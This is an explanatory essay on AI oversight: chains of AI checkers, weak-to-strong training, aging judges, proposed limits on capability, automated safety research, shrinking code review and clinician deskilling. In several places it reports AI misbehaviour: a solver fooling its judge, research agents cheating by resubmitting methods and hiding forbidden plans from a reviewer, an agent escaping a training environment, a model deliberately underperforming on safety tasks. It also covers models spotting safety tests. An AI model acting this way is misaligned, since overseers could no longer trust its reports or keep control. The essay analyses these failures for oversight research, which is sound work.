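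Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the links are independent, and Engels and colleagues warn that they may not be. Dependence can make the whole chain more likely to hold. If one method of checking works either for every generation or for none, and there is a 99 percent chance that it works, then there is a 99 percent chance that all twenty links hold. Shared errors make several checkers less useful when they examine the same work, but in a chain it is better for failures to happen together, because a single failure breaks the chain.

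Each model in the chain helps to train the next checker, so it can pass on its own blind spots. If the seventh model overlooks a certain kind of security hole, it will approve code with that hole while it helps to train the eighth, which will probably learn to overlook it too. By the twelfth, no model in the chain reports such holes, and developers see no problem. A model that deliberately hides something would be worse, because if it got through at the third link, it would be the checker at the fourth, and the 99 percent that developers had measured with honest checkers would no longer apply.

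Developers could occasionally have an old, well-understood model examine the newest one directly. The old model would not have inherited mistakes introduced later in the chain, but it would have to work across the whole capability gap at once, which the chain was supposed to avoid.

Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if developers repeat the whole process many times. They define a control half-life, the time it takes for the chance that people are still in control to fall to one half. If developers repeat the process every six months, and each round has a 5 percent chance of ending in a permanent loss of control, the half-life is just under seven years. Repeating it once a year would double the half-life without any improvement in the checking.

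### Students that do better than their teachers

A chain of AI models, each checking the next, could tolerate weaker overseers if the stronger models learned the intended task instead of copying their overseers' mistakes. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They had a weak model answer questions, then trained a stronger model on those answers, errors included. The stronger model usually did better than the weak one, probably because it already had many of the abilities the task required and the answers mainly showed it which ones to use.

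They measured success by the share of the gap that the student recovers,

(student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the score of the same strong model after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60, the student 72 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 60 percent of the gap. With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. For this it needed an adjustment to the training that encouraged it to stand by its own confident answers when the teacher disagreed.

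The result was encouraging, but the tasks were ones that people can do, and GPT-4's training data included many examples of people doing them. Skill at a task that no person has ever done well may be harder to bring out this way. Calculating the ceiling also requires correct answers, and without them developers can't tell whether a student has recovered 60 percent of the gap or 5 percent.

Goel and colleagues, who measured how similar models' mistakes are, reported in 2025 that a student trained by a weaker teacher gains more when the two know different things. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so these gains may shrink. A student can improve on a weak teacher by imitating its answers, but learning from the teacher's rewards seems riskier because the student tends to find whatever the teacher wrongly approves of. For example, the solver that Kenton, Janzer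 and colleagues trained without a critic learned to fool its judge.

### Judges that go out of date

When each generation of AI checks the next, the judge must reliably assess answers from a newer model than the ones it learned on. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how quickly judges go out of date. Companies often train a small model to act as a judge, because it costs less to run than a frontier model and its judgments are less affected by things like the length of an answer.

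The researchers sorted nine models into a weak group and a strong one. The weak models, from June to October 2024, solved 17 to 26 percent of a set of olympiad-style maths problems at the first attempt. The strong ones, from September 2024 to March 2025, solved 42 to 50 percent. The researchers made nine judges by training each of three models separately in three ways. Each judge saw a right and a wrong answer from the same model and had to pick the right one.

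All nine judges trained on the weak models' answers did worse on the strong models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points and 3.6 on average. That loss is modest, but less than a year of progress separated the weak models from the strong ones, and if each generation of AI checked the next, a similar loss would occur at every step.

Some of the drop may be due to harder questions, because each pair needs one wrong answer, which excludes questions that the strong models always got right. But training the judges on the strong models' answers improved their accuracy on those answers in all nine cases, by up to 7.6 points, which suggests that much of the drop came from the answers being unfamiliar.

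Judges trained on the newer answers still judged the older ones fairly well, scoring between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than judges trained on the older answers. Training a judge on old answers and then new ones gave the best balance. All the judges were somewhat worse on questions that weren't in their training data.

The practical advice is to retrain judges whenever a new generation of models arrives. This is straightforward for maths problems, because Singh and colleagues had an answer key showing which of the two new answers was right. A chain that has gone beyond what people can do would have no answer key, so the old judge would have to label the new model's answers, on which it has become less accurate.

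### Limiting the gap itself

If large capability gaps are the problem, developers could agree not to create them. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), by its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may surpass human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

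OpenAI's reason goes beyond catching errors. The company warns that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond people's control if it were vastly beyond their understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The railway with faultless timetables and no planners was in this position.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first limit is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal doesn't specify a number, who would check that companies comply, or a penalty if they don't. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in his commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

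That is too harsh, because a limit that rises only when safeguards improve would be a real constraint. But it depends on someone outside the company deciding whether the safeguards are adequate. OpenAI itself argues that shared rules are needed because careful companies otherwise fall behind. When one of its agents got out of a training environment in September, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which it says was costly.

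### Perplexity as the yardstick

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. A lower perplexity or loss means better predictions.

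OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a week earlier. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes his forecast that further transformative capabilities will appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (a perplexity of about 2, if the logarithms are natural). Pachocki wants developers to commit to stopping at a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as finding a successor to the current method of reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

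Such limits could arrive quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Crossing Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken 11 months at the old rate but takes less than seven weeks at the new one, which leaves little time to develop a new way of monitoring models.

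Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports two problems Anthropic raised. A limit on loss would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

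A limit on loss could miss large differences in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, according to Lorica. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which a limit on loss wouldn't restrict. A push towards more reinforcement learning would also be bad for oversight, because the solver learned to fool its judge through this kind of training. So a limit on loss might make base models less capable but finished models less trustworthy.

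Companies could also game the measure, since they would only have to make a model look worse at prediction. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model which never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, however capable it was. Auditors would notice that, but a company could more subtly halve every probability that its model gives to the correct next piece of text and spread the other half over nonsense. This would double the perplexity without removing any of the model's knowledge.

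Comparing companies is also awkward, because models read text in pieces called tokens and each company divides text differently. Suppose one model reads a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 49 percent, while another reads the same word as two tokens and gives each 70 percent. They predict the word equally well, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, but their perplexities per token are 2.04 and 1.43. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any limit than they are. This problem is simple to solve by scoring every model per character on the same text. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could build a shared test set fairly easily.

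They are more concerned that, while the limit was in place, companies would go on discovering better training methods without using them. If one company broke the agreement, or a rival stole the methods, capability could jump. A chain of overseers would then have one very large gap in capability instead of several small ones. They still favour the proposal, preferably with limits on this research as well, because it would gain time and companies could improve the standard later. Kaplan's objections show that a limit on perplexity needs other limits beside it, which is compatible with supporting the proposal. Pachocki himself had written of "perplexity and other measurements".

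On the day of OpenAI's statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that his company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Two weeks may be enough to retrain a judge on the new model's answers, but it is very little time to find a fault that the model is hiding.

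Perplexity also doesn't measure the ability of the people or models doing the checking, although the gap depends on them just as much. A more direct limit would use tests like those of Engels and colleagues. Developers could hide faults in a new model's work and allow the next step up only if the current overseers caught, say, 99 percent of them. This would measure the gap itself, and a company could improve its result by giving the overseers better tools. However, the faults would have to resemble those a more capable model might produce, and the people designing the test may not be able to imagine them.

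## Judging safety research that has no answer key

Working out what faults to plant in a model's work is itself a research problem, and AI companies increasingly want AI to do this kind of research. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, calls this the companies' main strategy for alignment. They want to automate safety research because, at a human pace, it would fall behind if AI sped up the rest of AI development. But someone then has to tell good safety research from bad, often years before events show which is which.

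Suppose a company's team of AI agents reports that it has built a lie detector for language models. The agents trained 50 models to deceive, and their detector, which reads a model's internal activity, caught 99 percent of the lies. Anyone with the files can rerun the experiment and confirm that figure. But the company wants to know whether the detector will work on its next model, which may have learned to deceive without anyone training it to.

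In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks which parts of alignment research people can evaluate by experiment, which by formal argument and which only by judgement. An experiment settles the 99 percent figure here. A proof might limit how often the detector raises false alarms, provided that new cases resemble the old ones. Whether they will is a matter of judgement until the new model exists, and perhaps long afterwards.

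### Ten failures that each had a metric

AI agents already do well at the part of safety research that experiments can settle. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models with about two to seven billion parameters. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), hallucination and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak.

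Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote a short paper describing a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. It then tried something else, with access to everything the other four had found.

The score came from three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

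(new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

Raising a score from 60 to 70 percent closes a quarter of the gap to 100 percent. Chen and colleagues combined the results across benchmarks using the geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and 2 percent on a third has an average of 34 percent but a geometric mean of 17 percent. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, its combined score is zero, so an agent can't win by exploiting the quirks of a single test. They also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

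For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

For comparison, 28 people spent up to eight hours each developing ideas. They had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, and all had published on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea improved every benchmark without damaging the model's other abilities. The people earned $150 an hour, and an agent cost about $4.

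Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was very uneven. The people had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and the scores had a random error of three points, the luckiest would look about eight points better than it was. The unseen benchmark offers some protection against this. Even so, for almost any problem that has a score, I would rather have 150 scored attempts than eight hours to think.

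Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents, also made the final decision on which cases were cheating, so it may have missed some because it shares the agents' blind spots.

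In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. This is an encouraging example of a weaker model improving a stronger one, though the audit score was also what Sonnet 5 was trying to improve.

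All of this depended on metrics that people had already built. Somebody had to notice sycophancy, decide that it mattered and write tests for it before any agent could start. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no benchmark, and that some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, which makes each experiment slow.

### How TASTE turned opinions into an answer key

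There is seldom an answer key for choosing what to research. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton built a benchmark for this from safety researchers' opinions. They began with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted them, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. The final set had 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One proposal would test whether an AI system that has experienced its own monitoring, including details such as delays, is better at evading it.

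Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher). Four people scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in two separate pairs and revised their scores. To test the results, Baig and colleagues checked how often one person's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the pair that person had not talked to.

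| Preferences compared, for the same question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

In most cases, then, experienced researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance. Discussion improved agreement only among those who ended up confident. The last figure rests on 18 comparisons, but it was the best guide available, so Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

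Baig and colleagues then had to estimate how well a person would do on these pairs. Most pairs combine proposals from different questions, which often had different reviewers, so often nobody else had scored both. For each proposal, they therefore randomly picked a score from one of the two reviewers outside the original discussion. Leaving out ties, the proposal with the higher score matched the answer key 77 percent of the time.

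None of the 19 models tested came close. Claude Fable 5 did best with 60 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, scored 56 percent, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 51 percent. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, each scored 48 percent.

### What 92 pairs can show

A model that is right 60 percent of the time will not score exactly 60 percent on 92 pairs. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the luck involved, is

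√(0.6 × 0.4/92) ≈ 0.051

or about five percentage points. The usual 95 percent range is roughly twice that in either direction, so Fable 5's true rate could be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent. Someone tossing a coin would match its score about one time in 26. But if 19 people tossed coins, the best of them would match it about half the time.

The uncertainty is larger than this because the pairs overlap. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so a model that misjudges one of them can get ten of the 92 pairs wrong. On the 52 pairs without those proposals, Fable 5 scored 62 percent and the human estimate falls to about 70 percent. With so few pairs, that eight-point difference could easily be luck.

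Two results give better reason to think Fable 5 has some skill. Its score rose from 48 to 60 percent as Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer. According to their summary of *TASTE* on LessWrong, it was also right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs that combined different questions. That is 51 correct answers, so it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, far fewer than guessing would get.

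The models' written explanations suggest why. When both proposals answered the same question, the models preferred the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions to ignore this. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Developers can probably fix this bias, so the headline score may understate how close models are to the experts.

The low scores call for the same caution. On 92 pairs, someone tossing a coin will score below 40 percent or above 60 about one time in 20, so a score somewhat under 50 percent doesn't mean that a model systematically prefers the proposals researchers like less. But it is good evidence against expert-level agreement, because a judge who matched the answer key 77 percent of the time would almost never score near 50. Anthropic released Opus 5 nine months after Haiku 4.5, but it was not visibly better at predicting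 which safety proposals researchers like.

Small improvements will be invisible on a test of this size. Measuring a score to within three points would take about 1,000 independent pairs.

### Whether the experts are right

In the LessWrong discussion, a reader objected that the people had talked to each other but the models hadn't. One of the researchers agreed that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another commenter noted that Fable 5 had no web search and estimated that the people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. That is little time for a decision that could occupy two people for four months.

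More fundamentally, the 77 percent measures agreement between experts, and experts can agree and be wrong. Suppose two of them are equally good and make their mistakes independently. If each is right with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77

and p is about 0.87. On that assumption, a perfect judge would score only 87 percent, because 13 percent of the answer key would be wrong.

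But safety researchers read the same papers and often work in the same few places. If they all overrate a fashionable technique, they will agree about it, and the calculation doesn't measure how often they are right. A model that correctly rated the technique lower would lose points. One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 answers. When Baig and colleagues compared the answer key with the majority view of the other reviewers, it matched on 63 pairs and conflicted on 16. The rest were ties or splits.

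The recorded discussions show why the experts disagreed. In 17 percent of cases, somebody had misread the proposal, which a second look can fix. In 23 percent, they had different expectations about facts that only experiments can settle, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21 percent, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and there may be no correct answer.

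Anthropic uses human judgement as the ground truth, arguing that nothing else is available for the tasks that are hardest to verify. Substitutes exist for some purposes. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had language models write proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations. Both methods are cheaper than paying experts and less easily biased by one person's opinions, but they reward models for predicting what a field will do next, which is a poor standard if the field is neglecting something important.

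The obvious remedy is to carry out the proposals and see which ones work. The 50 proposals in TASTE would take about 33 person-years if two people spent four months on each. AI agents could do at least the experimental parts much faster. Somebody would still have to judge what the results meant for models that don't exist yet, and TASTE doesn't test that judgment. It covers the choice between proposals, but the greater danger is accepting a finished result that is wrong.

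### Wrong results that look right

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people to align the next. The agents might sabotage the work, or they might honestly fail to find a solution, in which case people would at least know about the failure. The paper argues that the plan could fail even if neither happens, because the research might contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents detect. People would then release a dangerous model while believing that they had made it safe.

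Their argument has three steps. Alignment research includes important tasks with no clear measure of success. Many of these tasks are hard to supervise, so mistakes get through. These mistakes are systematic, so doing more of the same research doesn't reveal them.

This could happen with the lie detector. Suppose the agents follow their first paper with 200 more, covering other languages, other models and subtler lies. Reviewers pick 20 at random and find that the code runs, the statistics are correct and the conclusions follow from the data. But all 201 papers use models that somebody trained to lie. If deception looks different inside a model that wasn't trained to lie, all the papers are wrong about the kind of deception that matters. The 200 later papers would then add little to the first because they share its bad assumption, just as extra checkers add little to a panel when they share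 a blind spot.

Training could make this worse. If developers reward agents for research that people rate highly, the agents will learn what persuades people, just as the solver trained without a critic learned to fool its judge. People are also harder to convince of an unwelcome result. A company waiting to release a model will look for mistakes in a paper that finds the model dangerous, but may check less carefully if the paper finds it safe.

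### What to hand over

Human research has the same problem, which is one answer to Bowkis and colleagues. The safety research of the past ten years had no answer key, and TASTE's reviewers could barely agree on what was worth doing. Anyone who rejects research by AIs for lacking certainty should reject most human research as well. But people at different institutions make somewhat different mistakes, and slowly enough for others to object. Thousands of copies of one model could build a whole field on the same mistake in a month and produce more papers than anyone could read.

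Critics could help here, since a judge who misses a bad assumption may recognise it when another system points it out. The debate experiments suggest this works when the critic is better than the judge at recognising what is correct. No model has yet shown this advantage on TASTE. A critic also doesn't help if it accepts the bad assumption as readily as the agents did.

A more cautious reply is to give AI systems only the work that people can score. The LessWrong post borrows Carlsmith's phrase "number-go-up" for such tasks, which include making models resist jailbreaks and finding a flaw deliberately trained into a model. frmsaul thinks people can safely give these tasks even to AI systems they don't trust, because anybody can measure the result. Human researchers could then spend their time deciding what to measure and understanding surprising results.

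This seems right for most of the work that Chen and colleagues tested, but "safely" needs some qualification. A method can raise the score while causing harm that nobody is measuring. For instance, training might teach a model to recognise safety tests and behave well only during them. When Chen and colleagues worked on larger models, they rejected any method that made a model more aware of being tested. They could do so because somebody had thought of the problem and knew how to measure it.

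A low score can also be misleading. frmsaul cites OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed on safety research tasks. If a model reports that a line of research leads nowhere, people may abandon it and, unlike with a false success, have no result to test. A benchmark with known solutions would help, because a model that is very good at ordinary machine learning but unexpectedly poor at safety research would stand out.

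People can also replace some of the judgement with experiments. A company could plant different hidden faults in several models, leave others alone, and ask the AI research agents which ones are safe to release. Because the company knows which models are faulty, it can count how often the agents' whole argument, including its assumptions, leads to the wrong decision. If they approve three of 20 faulty models, nobody should rely on their word alone for a real release. If they approve none of the 20, their error rate could still be as high as about 14 percent (the 95 percent upper confidence limit), and that limit applies only to faults like the ones the company planted.

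For now, it makes sense to let agents run and improve experiments that produce scores, and to require people to defend the assumptions that connect those scores to the next model. Agents could test a thousand versions of the lie detector within a week, but a person would still have to explain why a model that taught itself to lie should resemble the 50 that people trained to lie. If nobody can explain this, the company should delay the release.

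## Reviewing AI-written code, and keeping the skill to review it

Asking people to defend an AI system's work assumes that they have looked at it. In programming, people look at a shrinking share of the code AI writes, mainly because there is so much of it.

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 of these changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21 changes a month to 44, and by the end of that period the company attributed about 90 percent of changes to AI.

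Programmers "revert" a change when they undo it, usually because it broke something. The share of changes that were reverts fell slightly, so by that measure the company doubled its output without lowering quality.

### What the revert rate misses

A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault. Suppose a change to the company's customer-support software leaves deleted messages in a backup. The program works and no customer complains, so nobody undoes the change until an outsider finds the messages. Code that works but is hard to maintain doesn't lead to reverts either. He and colleagues also found no surge of bug fixes in the two weeks after AI-written changes, though they couldn't match fixes to changes. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but accept that their data would not show slower damage.

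Review itself changed a great deal.

| Share of changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company produced 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and handled the extra load by approving about twice as many changes without comment as before.

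For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 by the end of the year. If the shares in the table apply to those totals, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose much faster, from 11 to 99.

This was one company with unlimited AI budgets, but public projects show something similar. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated changes on the code-sharing site GitHub get no review, and that AI agents do most of the reviewing that does happen. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), AI-assisted changes from developers who don't own the code they are changing get approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members.

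*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a finding that seems to conflict with this. Across 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code. Both can be true, because the people who review AI-written code may work harder at it while a growing share of that code gets no reviewer.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examines open-source projects at 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, regular contributors' code output rose by a median of 183 percent. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36 percent of their earlier rate where there were signs of AI use, and to 46 percent elsewhere. Together, these figures suggest that reviewers write about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but spread them over nearly three times as much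 code.

### Examining the people instead of the code

The problem is further along at frontier AI companies. The same paper quotes Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had searched Lean's kernel for bugs, as writing that he barely looks at raw code anymore. It proposes that auditors test whether the people responsible for a piece of work at these companies understand it. If they don't, the company would not be allowed to release anything built on that work.

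Suppose a company's agents have rewritten the software that filters a model's training data. Auditors who have spent months learning the company's systems pick this work to review, either at random or because they saw few signs of human attention. They read the code, the experiments and the agents' logs, and prepare questions before telling the team. They then meet with the team before anyone could learn the material from scratch.

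The meeting is like a thesis defence and lasts perhaps 90 minutes. Without help from AI, the team explains how the filter works, why they chose this design, how it fails and what the experiments showed. Members can divide the questions between them, but each important point needs at least one member who can explain it. The team doesn't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can. The auditors grade what the team understood when it approved the work, so anything a member learned later doesn't count.

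The team can pass, pass on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fail. After a failure, the company must pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on the filter until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its right to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw earlier releases. Individuals face no penalty, which gives them less reason to bluff.

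A company could start with fairly few audits. If a quarter of all work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90. A small number of audits could easily miss a rarer problem.

A team could also pass with a fluent but wrong explanation. Its members may have learned about the filter by asking the model that wrote it, and the auditors may also use AI to prepare. If the model misdescribed its code, the team will repeat the mistake, the auditors will find that the explanation agrees with their notes, and the filter will pass. Short notice and follow-up questions protect against cramming but not against this kind of error.

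Auditors could guard against this by showing the team ten new documents, asking which ones the filter will remove, and then running it. A false account of the filter would often lead to wrong predictions, but not if the fault affects only documents that nobody thought to try. Even without this test, an audit would catch the more common case where nobody on the team knows how the filter works. That seems reason enough to try such audits, which no company has done yet.

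### Reviewing decisions instead of changes

Comprehension audits would limit AI development to a pace at which people can still understand it. In *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, Gholinejad (2026) assumes that many projects won't accept this limit and that people will stop reading most changes. People would instead review a project's decisions, which are far fewer than its changes.

Suppose an online shop decided not to store prices in customers' browsers because some customers had seen out-of-date prices. The code doesn't record this decision, because the decision was to leave something out. Months later, somebody asks an AI agent to make the site faster, and the agent stores the prices in the browser. The change works and passes every test.

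Gholinejad's system, OSTEON, is meant to catch this in four steps:

1. People record each decision with its reasons. They also record "contracts" between parts of the program, such as whether one part sends times to another in seconds or milliseconds.
2. Each record names the sources it rests on. At the start of every working session, a script flags any record whose sources have changed since somebody last confirmed it.
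3. Before a change takes effect, an AI agent compares it with the records.
4. If they conflict, as they do here, a person either rejects the change or replaces the old decision. No record changes without a person's approval.

A simple model shows why reading alone stops working. Suppose a team makes r changes a week, each change relies on k facts about the project, and each fact has a probability s of being out of date. Reviewers read a share ρ of the changes and catch a share d of the affected changes they read. The number of affected changes that get through is

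r × [1 − (1 − s)ᵏ] × (1 − ρd)

Gholinejad illustrates this with k = 5, s = 5 percent and d = 80 percent. The table adds the assumption that people can read 100 changes a week.

| Changes per week | Safeguard | Affected changes that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | People read all of them | 4.5 |
| 300 | People read 100 of them | 50 |
| 300 | People read 100, and only 1% of facts are out of date | 11 |
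| 300 | An automatic check of every change catches 90% | 7 |

Tripling the output multiplies the escapes by 11, but these numbers are invented, and a change that relies on an outdated fact may still be correct. There is some evidence that written project knowledge is often wrong. Of 452 very popular projects on GitHub, about half had a file describing the project for AI agents. In the median file that mentioned locations in the code, between 9.5 and 22 percent of those locations didn't exist, depending on how Gholinejad counted. However, files that hadn't been updated as the project changed were no worse than others, so it's unclear how many of these errors come from files going out of date.

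The automatic check in the last row has to be very good, but in OSTEON's first version an AI agent does it, and that agent may overlook the same conflict as the agent that wrote the change. It also can't find conflicts with unrecorded decisions, and people may not keep the records up to date. Gholinejad reports no measured benefit and acknowledges that OSTEON's own development history contains no decision records.

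The idea is sound when an ordinary program can do the checking. People can agree that a time is in milliseconds and let software enforce it, much as specialists vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and left Lean to check 17 million lines. The decision about prices is harder, because somebody first had to realise it was worth recording, probably someone who had dealt with the complaints. People who have never built or repaired such a site may not know which decisions matter, so this kind of review also depends on experience that the new way of working no longer provides.

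### Whether doctors lose their eye

There is some direct evidence that AI hinders learning to program. The paper on comprehension audits cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding, code reading and debugging, and didn't make them significantly faster on average. Whether people lose skills they already have is a separate question, and the best-known evidence on that comes from medicine.

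During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A common measure of skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and switched it on only on randomly chosen days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 from the roughly three months after, all done without AI.

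The detection rate fell by 6 points, from 28.4 to 22.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The study can't show that AI caused the drop, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), suggested that the increased workload might have caused the drop. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they were highest to begin with, as one would expect if those initial rates were partly luck.

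The results from the days with AI add to the doubt. Randomised trials had found that such tools raise detection by about 8 percentage points, yet these doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit because exposure to AI had already weakened the doctors' unaided work. But a change in patients or workload would lower detection both with and without AI, and explains the figures at least as well.

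In a Norwegian trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it, and after researchers took it away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The experienced doctors' rate was 28.3 percent before AI and 27.2 percent after it, not a significant change. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 percent before AI to 39.5 percent with it, then fell to 36.3 percent after it was removed, which was not significantly different from their starting rate.

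Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Perhaps doctors pay less attention while they are used to having help, and recover when the help is removed. This would also explain how doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could get worse in three months. But the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a lasting loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a drop of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had about 17 months of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss.

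*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Deskilling among doctors is therefore a reasonable worry, but it has not been established. What happens over three months, or even three years, is also a poor guide to what happens when people go their whole careers without working unaided.

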